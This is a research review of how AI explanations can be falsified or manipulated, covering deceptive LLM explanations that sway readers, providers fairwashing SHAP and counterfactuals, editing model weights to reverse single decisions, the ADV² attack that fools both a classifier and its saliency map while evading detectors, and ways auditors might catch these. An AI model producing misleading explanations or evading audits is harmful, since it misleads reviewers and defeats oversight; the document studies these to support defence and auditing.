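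These rankings rest on too little data. On average, each of the 126 framings received about 45 ratings of wrong answers (about 5,700 in total) and only about 15 of right ones. The 42 framings with equations received even fewer, because the researchers used them only for mathematics and logic. Questions in those subjects received 826 ratings with wrong answers and 162 with right ones. Even if all of those ratings had involved equations, each framing with equations would have averaged about 20 ratings of wrong answers and four of right ones.

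Averages based on a few ratings tend to be extreme, and the published ranking shows this. Framings with equations make up a third of the total, but they account for all ten of the worst and five of the ten best. One framing appears twice among the ten worst, at −1.44 and −1.24, so at least one of those entries must be a mistake.

The broader patterns are based on more ratings. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than explanations that gave reasons without them, and they generally trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or sympathy. Imitating a dry expert report would probably work well for an attacker, although the experiment doesn't show which combination of features works best.

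An explanation's logic also affects how well it persuades. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be right whenever the explanation is true. In one example, GPT-3 supported a headline saying that the American broadcaster Newsmax planned to expand. Its explanation was that the network backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true without any plan to expand, so the explanation is invalid.

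People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. The researchers included roughly equal numbers of each kind. If the numbers were exactly equal, the estimates imply that valid explanations added about 0.5 points to the effect of the verdict alone, and invalid ones about 0.15. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

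Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but they didn't test such teaching. The teaching would also protect people from only some false explanations. A reader can spot an invalid argument by logic alone, even if every statement in it is true. But a valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false statement, and a reader has to know or check the facts to catch it.

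Some false explanations make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. They gave some participants "bogus" explanations, which were meant to sound plausible but didn't reflect how the AI reached its prediction. A smaller share of these participants followed the AI than of those who saw no explanation, and people tended to keep to their own intuitions. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, some earlier studies found that even incorrect explanations raised trust, while others found that nonsensical or poor ones lowered it. An attacker with only a weak explanation to offer may therefore mislead more people by showing the answer alone.

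Some of the experiments used only the better deceptive explanations, which affects how widely the results apply. Fan and colleagues had another language model rate their explanations and removed the least convincing ones. Danry and colleagues generated five explanations of each kind for every headline and kept the one that scored best on automatic measures of relevance and repetition. A capable attacker would also select explanations, but one who sent out everything a model wrote might persuade fewer people.

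### When people notice the error

People noticed wrong answers more readily when the questions were easy. Fan and colleagues had a language model grade the difficulty of each question, and their estimates imply these average trust ratings:

| Difficulty | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard | 4.52 | 4.72 |

On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The same was true in medicine and biology, where the average trust rating was 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones, and in business. In law and social science, people trusted right answers more, by 5.04 to 3.92. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to authoritative explanations in subjects that depend on facts. But the questions may explain part of the pattern, because the mix of right and wrong answers varied by subject. Right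 answers received 28% of the ratings in medicine and biology but only 16% in mathematics and logic.

Difficulty had the opposite effect in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022). Participants solved mazes with an AI that, in the easier conditions, gave wrong answers to six of the 30 test questions. When the mazes were hard, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers if it also highlighted its path through the maze. These explanations were honest, and tracing a highlighted path presumably takes less effort than solving a hard maze. A paragraph about a hard medical question offers no such shortcut. Hard questions may therefore make people vulnerable to a false explanation mainly when checking it is as hard as answering the question.

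Knowing the subject helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, as their ability to judge easy questions suggests. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a bird identification study by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers 1.3 points more than wrong ones.

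Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. They suggest that overconfidence may be the cause, and recommend comparing self-ratings with a test of knowledge. They also tested whether participants reflect on a question before accepting the first answer that comes to mind. Higher scores on this short test offered no significant protection against wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by verdicts given without explanations, but adding explanations didn't significantly increase this difference.

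Fan and colleagues report that less educated people, younger people and those who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable, but their evidence is weak. People with master's degrees gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 4.38, within the range of 4.37 to 4.53 for people with less education. Their trust fell further between right and wrong answers than less educated people's did, mainly because they trusted the right ones more. Trust fell sharply among participants aged 65 or over, from 4.94 for right answers to 3.92 for wrong ones, but there were only five of them. Those who had trusted AI most at the start rated right answers at 5.78 and wrong ones at 4.6, so they distinguished between the two better than participants did on average.

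The experiment gives little reason to expect people to learn from exposure alone. Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Fan and colleagues also counted a rating of 3 or below as detecting an attack, and found that trust in the next answer fell from 4.1 after one detection to nearly 2 after ten in a row. This may not show growing suspicion, as they interpret it, because someone who rates every answer at 2 would also have long runs of "detections" followed by a low rating.

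Any protection that depends on examining an explanation also depends on people reading it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not always read the explanations in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would. A reviewer who skips an explanation avoids its false reasons but also misses any flaw in them that would have exposed a wrong answer. She still sees the answer itself, which accounted for most of the harm in Danry and colleagues' experiment.

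## What would an auditor need in order to detect a manipulated explanation?

An auditor needs evidence that wasn't chosen by the provider. In many audits, the provider picks the explanation method and its settings, and runs the model that answers the auditor's queries. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) object to relying on such explanations when the provider and the person receiving them have opposing interests. A company that builds a skin cancer detection tool wants doctors to understand it, but a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't use to contest the refusal.

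The bank can shape the explanation without falsifying anything, because it chooses the method, the settings, the exact model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues used small public datasets to show how much these choices matter. For one person in census income data, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while a counterfactual-based method attributed the most to the ninth. In the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

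Choosing between similar models also changes the explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when both made the same prediction for a person. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels.

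Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can say which of several plausible explanations is correct. An auditor can accept this and still call some explanations false, such as one that names an irrelevant column when race alone decided the case. The ambiguity mainly helps a provider whose model uses many features, because different explanation methods can reasonably rank those features in different orders.

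They also argue that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. *XAudit* (2022) gives some reason not to ignore them, since every type of explanation it tested greatly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. But it leaves audits with incorrect explanations, the kind a dishonest provider would supply, to future work.

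### What each kind of access can expose

| What the auditor has | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One decision and its explanation | A reason that contradicts the decision or the applicant's record | An invented reason that fits this one case |
| Many decisions and explanations | A reason that fails for other people | A scaffolded model that recognises artificial records |
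| Records the provider did not choose | A biased sample behind a SHAP result | A misleading surrogate that also fits new people |
| The model's weights | A replaced explanation procedure | A model retrained to produce false saliency maps |
| Training data and code | Weights edited after training | A model picked from many for one convenient answer |
| Proof that the audited model is the one in use | A harmless model shown only to the auditor | A misleading explanation of the model in use |

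*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives them another reason. The paper proves that a single explanation can't expose the lie. The provider makes its discriminatory decision, invents a second model that uses only permitted features and gives this person the same answer, then explains the second model. A suitable model always exists because it has to match only one decision. For yes-or-no decisions, half of all possible models that use only permitted features would work.

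If the real model is a decision tree, the provider can invent the second model by deleting questions. Suppose a club turns away guests in disguise only if they are 60 or older. When a 62-year-old arrives in disguise, the program deletes the question about age and keeps the branch he followed. The remaining tree turns away everyone in disguise, so the bouncer tells him the disguise was the reason. The lie becomes clear when a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in.

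Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted features but get different decisions. A model has at least one such pair if and only if it relies on forbidden features. To see how hard the pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset and swapped sensitive features between applicants' records. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status together changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

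They calculate that a user would need to test 160 pairs for all four features, or 2,555 for sex and marital status, to be 99% confident of catching a discriminatory model. The average rates at which pairs expose the model imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700. If each pair has a 4.25% chance of exposing the model, there is about a 1% chance that all 106 will miss it. A regulator could run any of these tests, but a single refused applicant could not, and a provider can block users who send too many queries.

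An auditor can identify an incoherent pair from records and decisions alone, which supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test decisions directly. The explanation still gives her a specific claim to check, for example that the disguise was the reason for a decision. But if she checks it by swapping features in a record, a scaffolded model may detect the change and give a harmless output. Matched pairs of real applicants avoid this problem but are harder to find.

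### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Users could also pool their decisions and explanations to check whether the explanations hold for one another. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many records this takes. They treat an explanation as a simple rule g that claims to match the model f in some region R around the applicant. Its error is

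Pr( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R ),

where x′ is another person drawn from the population. The auditor can estimate this error only from people who fall inside the region.

The number of records an auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation applies to. If an explanation applies to 1% of applicants, 1,000 records will include about ten people she can check it against, but if it applies to one applicant in a million, she needs about a million records to find one. A provider could therefore make its explanations almost impossible to check by making each one apply to very few people.

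An explanation may cover only a tiny region even when the provider is honest. In one constructed example with d features, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a linear explanation either is wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. The example uses artificial data on three concentric spheres. The researchers argue that the regions must be similarly small for real saliency maps, but they don't measure them.

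"Auditing Local Explanations is Hard" concludes that groups of users can "never" guarantee that explanations are trustworthy. This is too strong for a loan model with few features, because the paper accepts that some explanations of such models apply to enough people to be checked. Its analysis also excludes SHAP, which doesn't specify a region where its explanation should hold.

### Independent records, weights and code

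An auditor with her own records can choose SHAP's background data, which would have prevented the company's manipulation in Laberge and colleagues' scenario. Her own records won't expose every manipulation, though. Most of Aïvodji and colleagues' fairwashed surrogates kept their fidelity to the original model when applied to new people, and Confidential Guardian can't detect falsified uncertainty about a group missing from the auditor's records.

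An auditor who has the model's weights can run any explanation method herself, so the provider cannot show her only the most flattering result. But if the provider has retrained the model to produce false saliency maps, she will get the same false maps when she computes them herself. She will also miss a backdoor unless she happens to test an input that contains the trigger.

With the training data and code, an auditor can check where a model's weights came from. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways of producing a model that gives one desired answer. "Hard manipulation" edits the weights of a finished model, while "soft manipulation" trains many ordinary models and keeps one that gives that answer. A bank being sued could use either to get a model that refuses the plaintiff. The paper is about predictions, but the diabetes example shows that a provider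 who can choose the model can also influence its explanations.

Hard manipulation works on models whose last step is a weighted sum of learned features, which includes most neural networks and tree-based models. Write φ(x) for the learned features of person x. The provider looks for a change d to the weights such that

d · φ(target) = Δ, and d · φ(x′) = 0 for everyone else,

where Δ is the desired change in the target's raw score. The provider can do this for any chosen person if the vectors φ(x) are linearly independent, which requires at least as many adjustable weights as distinct people. Chou and colleagues used four standard datasets and could reverse the decision about every person in the validation data except one. Each time, the Brier score stayed within 1% of the reference model's.

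An auditor could detect the change by running the training code, which would produce the original model, but not by querying the edited model. Soft manipulation would pass this check because the code and data reproduce the selected model exactly. The researchers could reverse decisions for 12.8% of 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit and 48.5% of 200 German loan applicants by searching among models whose Brier scores were within 1% of the reference model's. Adding other measures of accuracy, calibration and fairness to the selection criteria cut these shares to 9.3% and 35.0%.

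To catch soft manipulation, the auditor needs a plan that the provider registered before training, stating which models it would try and how it would choose among them. Hinns and colleagues similarly recommend standardised, reproducible procedures for counterfactuals over trying to detect manipulation afterwards. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards for high-stakes models and found none that required such a plan. They accept that a plan would be hard to follow for a model that a company keeps updating. In that case they recommend keeping dated versions, so that a court can examine the model that made the disputed decision.

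### Catching a provider that gives auditors special answers

A thorough audit is of little use if the provider applies a different model to its customers from the one audited. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* simulated a platform whose real model gave women favourable decisions at 0.24 times the rate for men. The auditor required a ratio of at least 0.8, following a US guideline for employment decisions.

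Suppose the model approves 50% of men and 12% of women. If the platform reports 32% of the refused women as approved, the women's reported rate rises to about 40%, or 0.8 times the men's rate. The auditor can detect this by collecting decisions from the public interface that customers use, even if those records don't state anyone's sex. In the simulation, the auditor inferred sex from the last letters of first names and was right 94.2% of the time.

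These guesses make some records disagree even when the platform is honest. Write p for the accuracy of the guesses and γ for the share of decisions that the platform falsified. The chance that a pair of records disagrees is 1 − p for an honest platform and

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

for a dishonest one. With 127 comparisons, the auditor should expect about 7 disagreements from an honest platform and about 43 from one that falsified 32% of the decisions. She accuses the platform only if the count is too high for guessing errors to be a likely explanation, which here means more than about 12.

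The paper reports a 70% chance of detection at this setting, with the 127 comparisons taken from a total of 750 queries. By the paper's own formula, detection should be almost certain, so either the 70% figure is wrong or the simulation differs from the formula. Using more of the queries for comparisons made detection more likely but made the estimate of the gap between men and women less precise.

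The method also fails if the platform recognises the auditor on its public interface or supplies the estimate of how accurate the guesses are. In the second case, the platform could understate their accuracy to pass off its false answers as guessing errors. A bank has no public feed of decisions, so an auditor would probably have to collect them from applicants.

A provider can also adapt its explanations to what it expects an auditor to check. If an auditor tests only the factors named in an explanation, the provider can protect a factor from testing by leaving it out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the explanation removes this incentive, without increasing the total number of checks. A regulator with 100 checks on a bank's model could use ten to test features such as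 sex and postcode, whether or not the bank's explanations mention them. The five language models tested responded to such incentives when the researchers spelled them out, but did not reliably work them out for themselves. These tests do not show how a company would respond.

### Testing outcomes without an explanation

The auditor can also ignore explanations and compare decisions by group. This comparison is unaffected by tricks that change only the explanation, but it requires genuine decisions and some record of each person's group. Small groups also give imprecise results. An approval rate of 50% among 22 people has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

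A gap in outcomes between groups doesn't show what caused it, and a provider may attribute it to legitimate features such as income. Changing only the sex on each record would reveal direct use of sex but not the use of a feature that stands in for it. Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two applicants, identical except for their group, who both get loans even though the model counts debt more heavily against one group. A refused applicant also can't learn from group rates why the bank refused her.

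### Using a model that people can read

A provider doesn't need a separate explanation if its model is simple enough to read, such as a scorecard that adds up points. Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She rejected the common view that simpler models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful features, such as loan records.

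Bordt and colleagues' experiments partly fit her view, since linear regression performed about as well as a random forest on the diabetes and breast cancer data. But both datasets are small, and the result may not hold for photographs or text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this against a dishonest provider.

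The theorem by Chou and colleagues gives one reason to expect that a provider has limited room to manipulate a scorecard. A scorecard with ten adjustable weights can't satisfy separate conditions for 1,000 different applicants. At most ten applicants have a score that the provider could change without changing anyone else's. The provider could still train many scorecards and keep the most convenient one, or use postcodes as a substitute for ethnic group. It could also publish a scorecard but make decisions with another model, so the auditor would still need to compare the scorecard with real decisions.

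### What the law requires

European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so people may still have this right even when a loan officer makes the final choice.

In February 2025, the same court explained what the information must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give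 it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" rule out an invented reason, but the judgment sets no technical test for detecting one. Counterfactuals, which tell people how different data would have changed the result, can also be cherry-picked. The regulator or court may be able to check more than the applicant can, but only if it gets enough information about the model.

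Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those used for credit scoring, when a decision that relies on them has serious effects and no other EU law already provides the right. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a bank that buys a model may have to pass on one that it can't check itself.

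Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For listed uses such as credit scoring, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, a bank could argue that applicants can't rely on it before then.

American lenders must tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or that they can request those reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, comes closest to requiring faithful explanations. It says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and must include every principal one.

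But the commentary lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and another with the average for people who only just passed. This choice can change the main reason:

| | Payment history | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant's points | 10 | 5 |
| Average for all applicants | 25 | 12 |
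| Average for those who only just passed | 18 | 16 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on payment history, by 15 points to 7. Compared with those who only just passed, she falls furthest behind on time in her job, by 11 points to 8.

None of these European or American rules requires a technical test of faithfulness before a lender uses an explanation. In most of the settings Chou and colleagues reviewed, regulators or courts can demand training data or source code, but usually only through a specific request or court order.

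## Does reviewing AI decisions through explanations give attackers a new way in?

Showing a loan officer an explanation gives an attacker one more thing to falsify, but it might also help the officer notice a wrong recommendation. Which effect is larger depends on whether reviewers use explanations to find errors, how often someone manipulates the explanations, and whether anyone can check them independently.

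### A separate target

Fan and colleagues argue that the channel between an AI system and its user is open to attack even when the model is secure. Most security work protects the model's data, weights and predictions. An attacker who rewrites an explanation before it reaches the screen changes none of these, so the accuracy figures and the log of decisions look normal. An organization would notice only if it kept the model's original explanation and compared it with what the reviewer saw.

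False explanations can also do damage that the same advice without an explanation can't. Li and Yin's manipulated attributions made people's decisions less fair, and incorrect explanations in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues taught people flawed reasoning. The AI's advice didn't change in either study. Without explanations, an attacker would have had to change the advice to get either result, and an accuracy check might have caught that.

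This argument is strongest for an attacker who can change the explanation but not the recommendation. An attacker who can change the recommendation could turn an approval into a refusal and rely on the officer to defer to it.

### Would reviewers accept the bare output anyway?

If reviewers mostly defer to the AI's verdict, an attacker gains little by manipulating the explanation too. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the wrong verdict alone caused about 70% of the damage to people's beliefs about headlines. Honest explanations also seem to change decisions very little on average. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. AI advice with an explanation improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over AI advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If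 scores in a typical study had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 0.09 would be about 1.4 points.

Even that may be too high, because the improvement was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. Haag covers feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example, so the result is weaker evidence about the written reasons that language models give.

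Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that an explanation that simply makes people follow the AI more often helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press article, describes an experiment in which narrative explanations made people follow recommendations more often without improving their decisions.

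An eye-tracking study of nurse scheduling suggests how this happens. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who saw explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan. They accepted about as much of the AI's advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The paper concludes that the explanation worked as "a reassurance cue rather than as evidence to be evaluated".

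However, false explanations can have a large effect even if honest ones have a small effect on average. An attacker can choose an explanation for its influence on the reader, and a reviewer who looks to explanations for reassurance is easy to persuade. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, the share of law students willing to deploy the same model ranged from about one in ten to almost nine in ten, depending on which explanation they saw.

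### Deceiving two displays at once

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a skin lesion so that a classifier misses a cancer. A doctor who sees a saliency map might notice that it highlights healthy skin, so the attacker has to both fool the classifier and keep the map looking normal. These aims can conflict because, according to *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024), the changes that most affect a classifier's output tend to fall on the most informative parts of an image, where an explanation method easily detects them.

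Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested whether an attacker could do both. Their attack, ADV², starts from an ordinary image and searches for a near-copy x that minimises

ℓ₁( f(x), c ) + λ · ℓ₂( g(x), m ), with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

In this formula, f is the classifier, g is the explanation method, c is the wrong class the attacker wants, and m is the map the attacker wants, usually the original image's map. The first term measures how far the classifier is from answering c, and the second measures how far the map is from m. This attack changes the classifier's answer, which the saliency attacks described earlier mostly held fixed.

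The team attacked two networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network had classified correctly. They set ε, the limit on how much each pixel value could change, at about 8 on the usual 256-level scale. They tried four explanation methods: the plain gradient map; CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM; MASK, which looks for regions that lower the network's score when replaced with noise; and RTS, which trains a second network to predict the map. An ordinary attack, which was not designed to control the map, always produced the chosen wrong answer.

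| Explanation method | Joint attack produces the wrong answer (ResNet, DenseNet) | Average change in the map, ordinary attack (ResNet) | Average change in the map, joint attack (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100%, 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100%, 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98%, 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100%, 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The change is the average difference per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Deceiving both displays therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by at most four percentage points. But these rates cover only how often the attack produced a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the maps separately, so they don't report how often both deceptions worked on the same image. They also judged by eye that the false maps were indistinguishable from the originals, and did not test this with independent viewers.

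The attack has other drawbacks. The attacker needs full access to the classifier and the explanation method. MASK takes more computation to fool, because it solves a new optimisation problem for every image. The joint attack was also somewhat easier to detect than the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector called feature squeezing, which compares the network's answers for an image and a simplified copy of it. It caught the joint attack more often in seven of eight comparisons. With one kind of smoothing, it detected 75% of joint attacks, compared with 52% of ordinary ones. The team considered the overall difference insignificant. When they adapted the joint attack to the detector, the detection rate fell to between 3% and 52%.

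They also proved that the two aims conflict for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. If p is the probability of the wrong class and Δmᵢ is the attribution to the change in pixel i, then

p(altered image) − p(original image) ≤ Σᵢ |Δmᵢ|.

Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore requires attributions that add up to at least 0.8. If that total is spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, each pixel gets about 0.000016, which nobody would see. The proof also uses the original image as the reference, so Δm is only a stand-in for the difference between the two maps a doctor might compare.

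Showing maps from more than one explanation method could offer better protection. Images altered to fool one method seldom produced normal maps with another. Those built to fool MASK changed the RTS map by 0.74, more than three times as much as the ordinary attack did. Zhang and colleagues propose using several methods together, but they did not test this, and an attacker could search for images that fool all of them. They did train a version of RTS to produce different maps for attacked images. The joint attack then no longer produced normal-looking maps, and the maps of ordinary images hardly changed.

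Showing an explanation alongside an AI's answer protects a reviewer only if an attacker has trouble controlling the explanation. A provider that wants to mislead the reviewer controls both, so the explanation gives it another way to persuade without making the deception harder. Outsiders can also easily get a misleading explanation from a language model, because once they trick it into a wrong answer, it will usually write reasons for that answer without further manipulation.

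### When explanations help reviewers catch errors

An explanation can help people find errors if they can check it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
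|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's written reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's written reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Persuasion alone can't explain the second row, because people who saw the AI's reasons accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy. But each group had only 20 people, and those who saw the reasons still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one may be a copying mistake.

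The written reasons did not help on visual puzzles, in which participants had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Participants who saw a language model's reasons corrected 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the two groups saw answers from different models. One plausible explanation is that readers can compare each step of a logical argument with the question, but find it harder to match a paragraph about shapes to a picture.

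Explanations have helped in some visual tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts inspected pictures of electronic products for defects. Those who used explainable AI identified defects more precisely than those who used a black-box system, and both groups took about 4.5 seconds per picture.

Reviewers also need a reason to check an AI's explanation against the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that some people spotted errors by doing this, but the type of explanation made no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI less tended to turn to the evidence, while those who trusted it more relied on its explanations. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".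 An attacker who raises a reviewer's trust may therefore make her less likely to look at the evidence that would expose the attack.

### How much manipulation is too much?

Whether explanations help a bank catch AI errors depends on how many of them are manipulated. Suppose its loan officers accept 40% of wrong outputs without explanations, 30% with honest explanations and 70% with manipulated ones. If 25 of 100 wrong outputs come with manipulated explanations and 75 with honest ones, the officers accept 25 × 0.7 + 75 × 0.3 = 40, the same number as without explanations. At these rates, explanations reduce accepted errors only if fewer than 25% of wrong outputs come with manipulated ones.

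Attackers may also choose the most expensive cases. If m is the share of wrong outputs with manipulated explanations, and an error in one of those cases costs k times as much as any other, explanations reduce the total cost only if

(1 − m) · (0.40 − 0.30) > k · m · (0.70 − 0.40).

With k = 10, this requires m to be below 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. The limit depends heavily on how much honest explanations help:

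| Wrong outputs accepted with honest explanations | Limit on m if all errors cost the same | Limit on m if manipulated errors cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 38% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

The 20-point improvement assumed in the first row is about as large as the one Cohen and colleagues found on the LSAT questions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no reduction in accepted errors, which corresponds to the last row. In that case, any manipulation makes explanations harmful by this measure. But the calculation leaves out correct outputs, and explanations may still be worthwhile if they stop officers from rejecting good advice.

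Manipulation probably won't affect a steady share of cases. An outsider who alters individual images might affect very few, but one who changes a shared prompt template affects every explanation until someone notices. If errors arrive evenly through the year, the altered template could stay in place for about 91 days before reaching a limit of 25%, or about 12 days before reaching a limit of 3.2%. A dishonest provider could manipulate every explanation from the start.

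### Known cases and missing evidence

The share of explanations manipulated in practice is the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. Fan and colleagues' compromised financial assistant, Laberge and colleagues' company and Rabanser and colleagues' lender are all hypothetical. The experiments show that people could falsify explanations and confidence scores outside the laboratory, but don't measure how often this happens.

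There are probably more cases of manipulation than are known, because a successful manipulation can leave a system's decisions and accuracy figures unchanged. A false explanation in a working system would not prove fraud, since honest methods also make mistakes. To prove fraud, an investigator would need evidence of intent, such as a planted instruction, a program that rewrites explanations, or records of a provider discarding explanations that mentioned race.

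### Designing the review step

A bank can reduce the risk by generating explanations outside the provider's control, so the provider can't choose the method or settings. If the bank must display the provider's text, the provider could digitally sign each explanation when the model generates it, so the bank could detect if other software later changes it. Neither measure protects against a model retrained to give false maps.

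Computer tests by Slack and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing reviewers explanations from two very different methods makes an attacker's task harder. But neither team tested whether a busy reviewer would notice when the explanations disagree, and the bank would need to know how much they normally disagree without an attack.

Reviewers could also judge a case before they see the AI's answer or explanation. Cohen and colleagues tried this with 27 people, who each solved up to 16 visual puzzles in three stages.

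| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy, but its explanation raised only their confidence. People who were more confident in their first judgement were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer, and each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. This reluctance to switch helps when the AI is wrong, but not when the reviewer's first judgement is wrong.

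Manipulation can still mislead people who give their own answers first, as it did in Danry and colleagues' experiment and in the test with photographs of cities. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared showing AI advice during people's own judgements with showing it separately, and concluded that no single design suits every use.

A stricter design would record the reviewer's first judgement and combine it with the AI's without letting her revise it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent judgements this way makes decisions more accurate. An explanation can't influence a judgement already recorded, but someone has to resolve the disagreements. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 loan applications, and an officer working alone is right 70% of the time whether or not the model is. She would disagree with 35 of the model's errors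 and 285 of its correct decisions. A second officer would have to review all 320 cases to have a chance of catching the 35 errors.

Some banks might prefer to use the model's confidence to decide which cases need a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how such a policy would have worked on their visual puzzles. The policy accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the participant's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants, but the share of AI errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The policy would also be vulnerable to the overconfidence attacks described earlier.

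Screen layout also matters. The nurse scheduling study found that explanations drew attention away from the plan, so a bank could put the applicant's record first and link each claim in the explanation to the entry that supports it. This would make false figures easier to catch, but it would not reveal a factor the explanation had left out.

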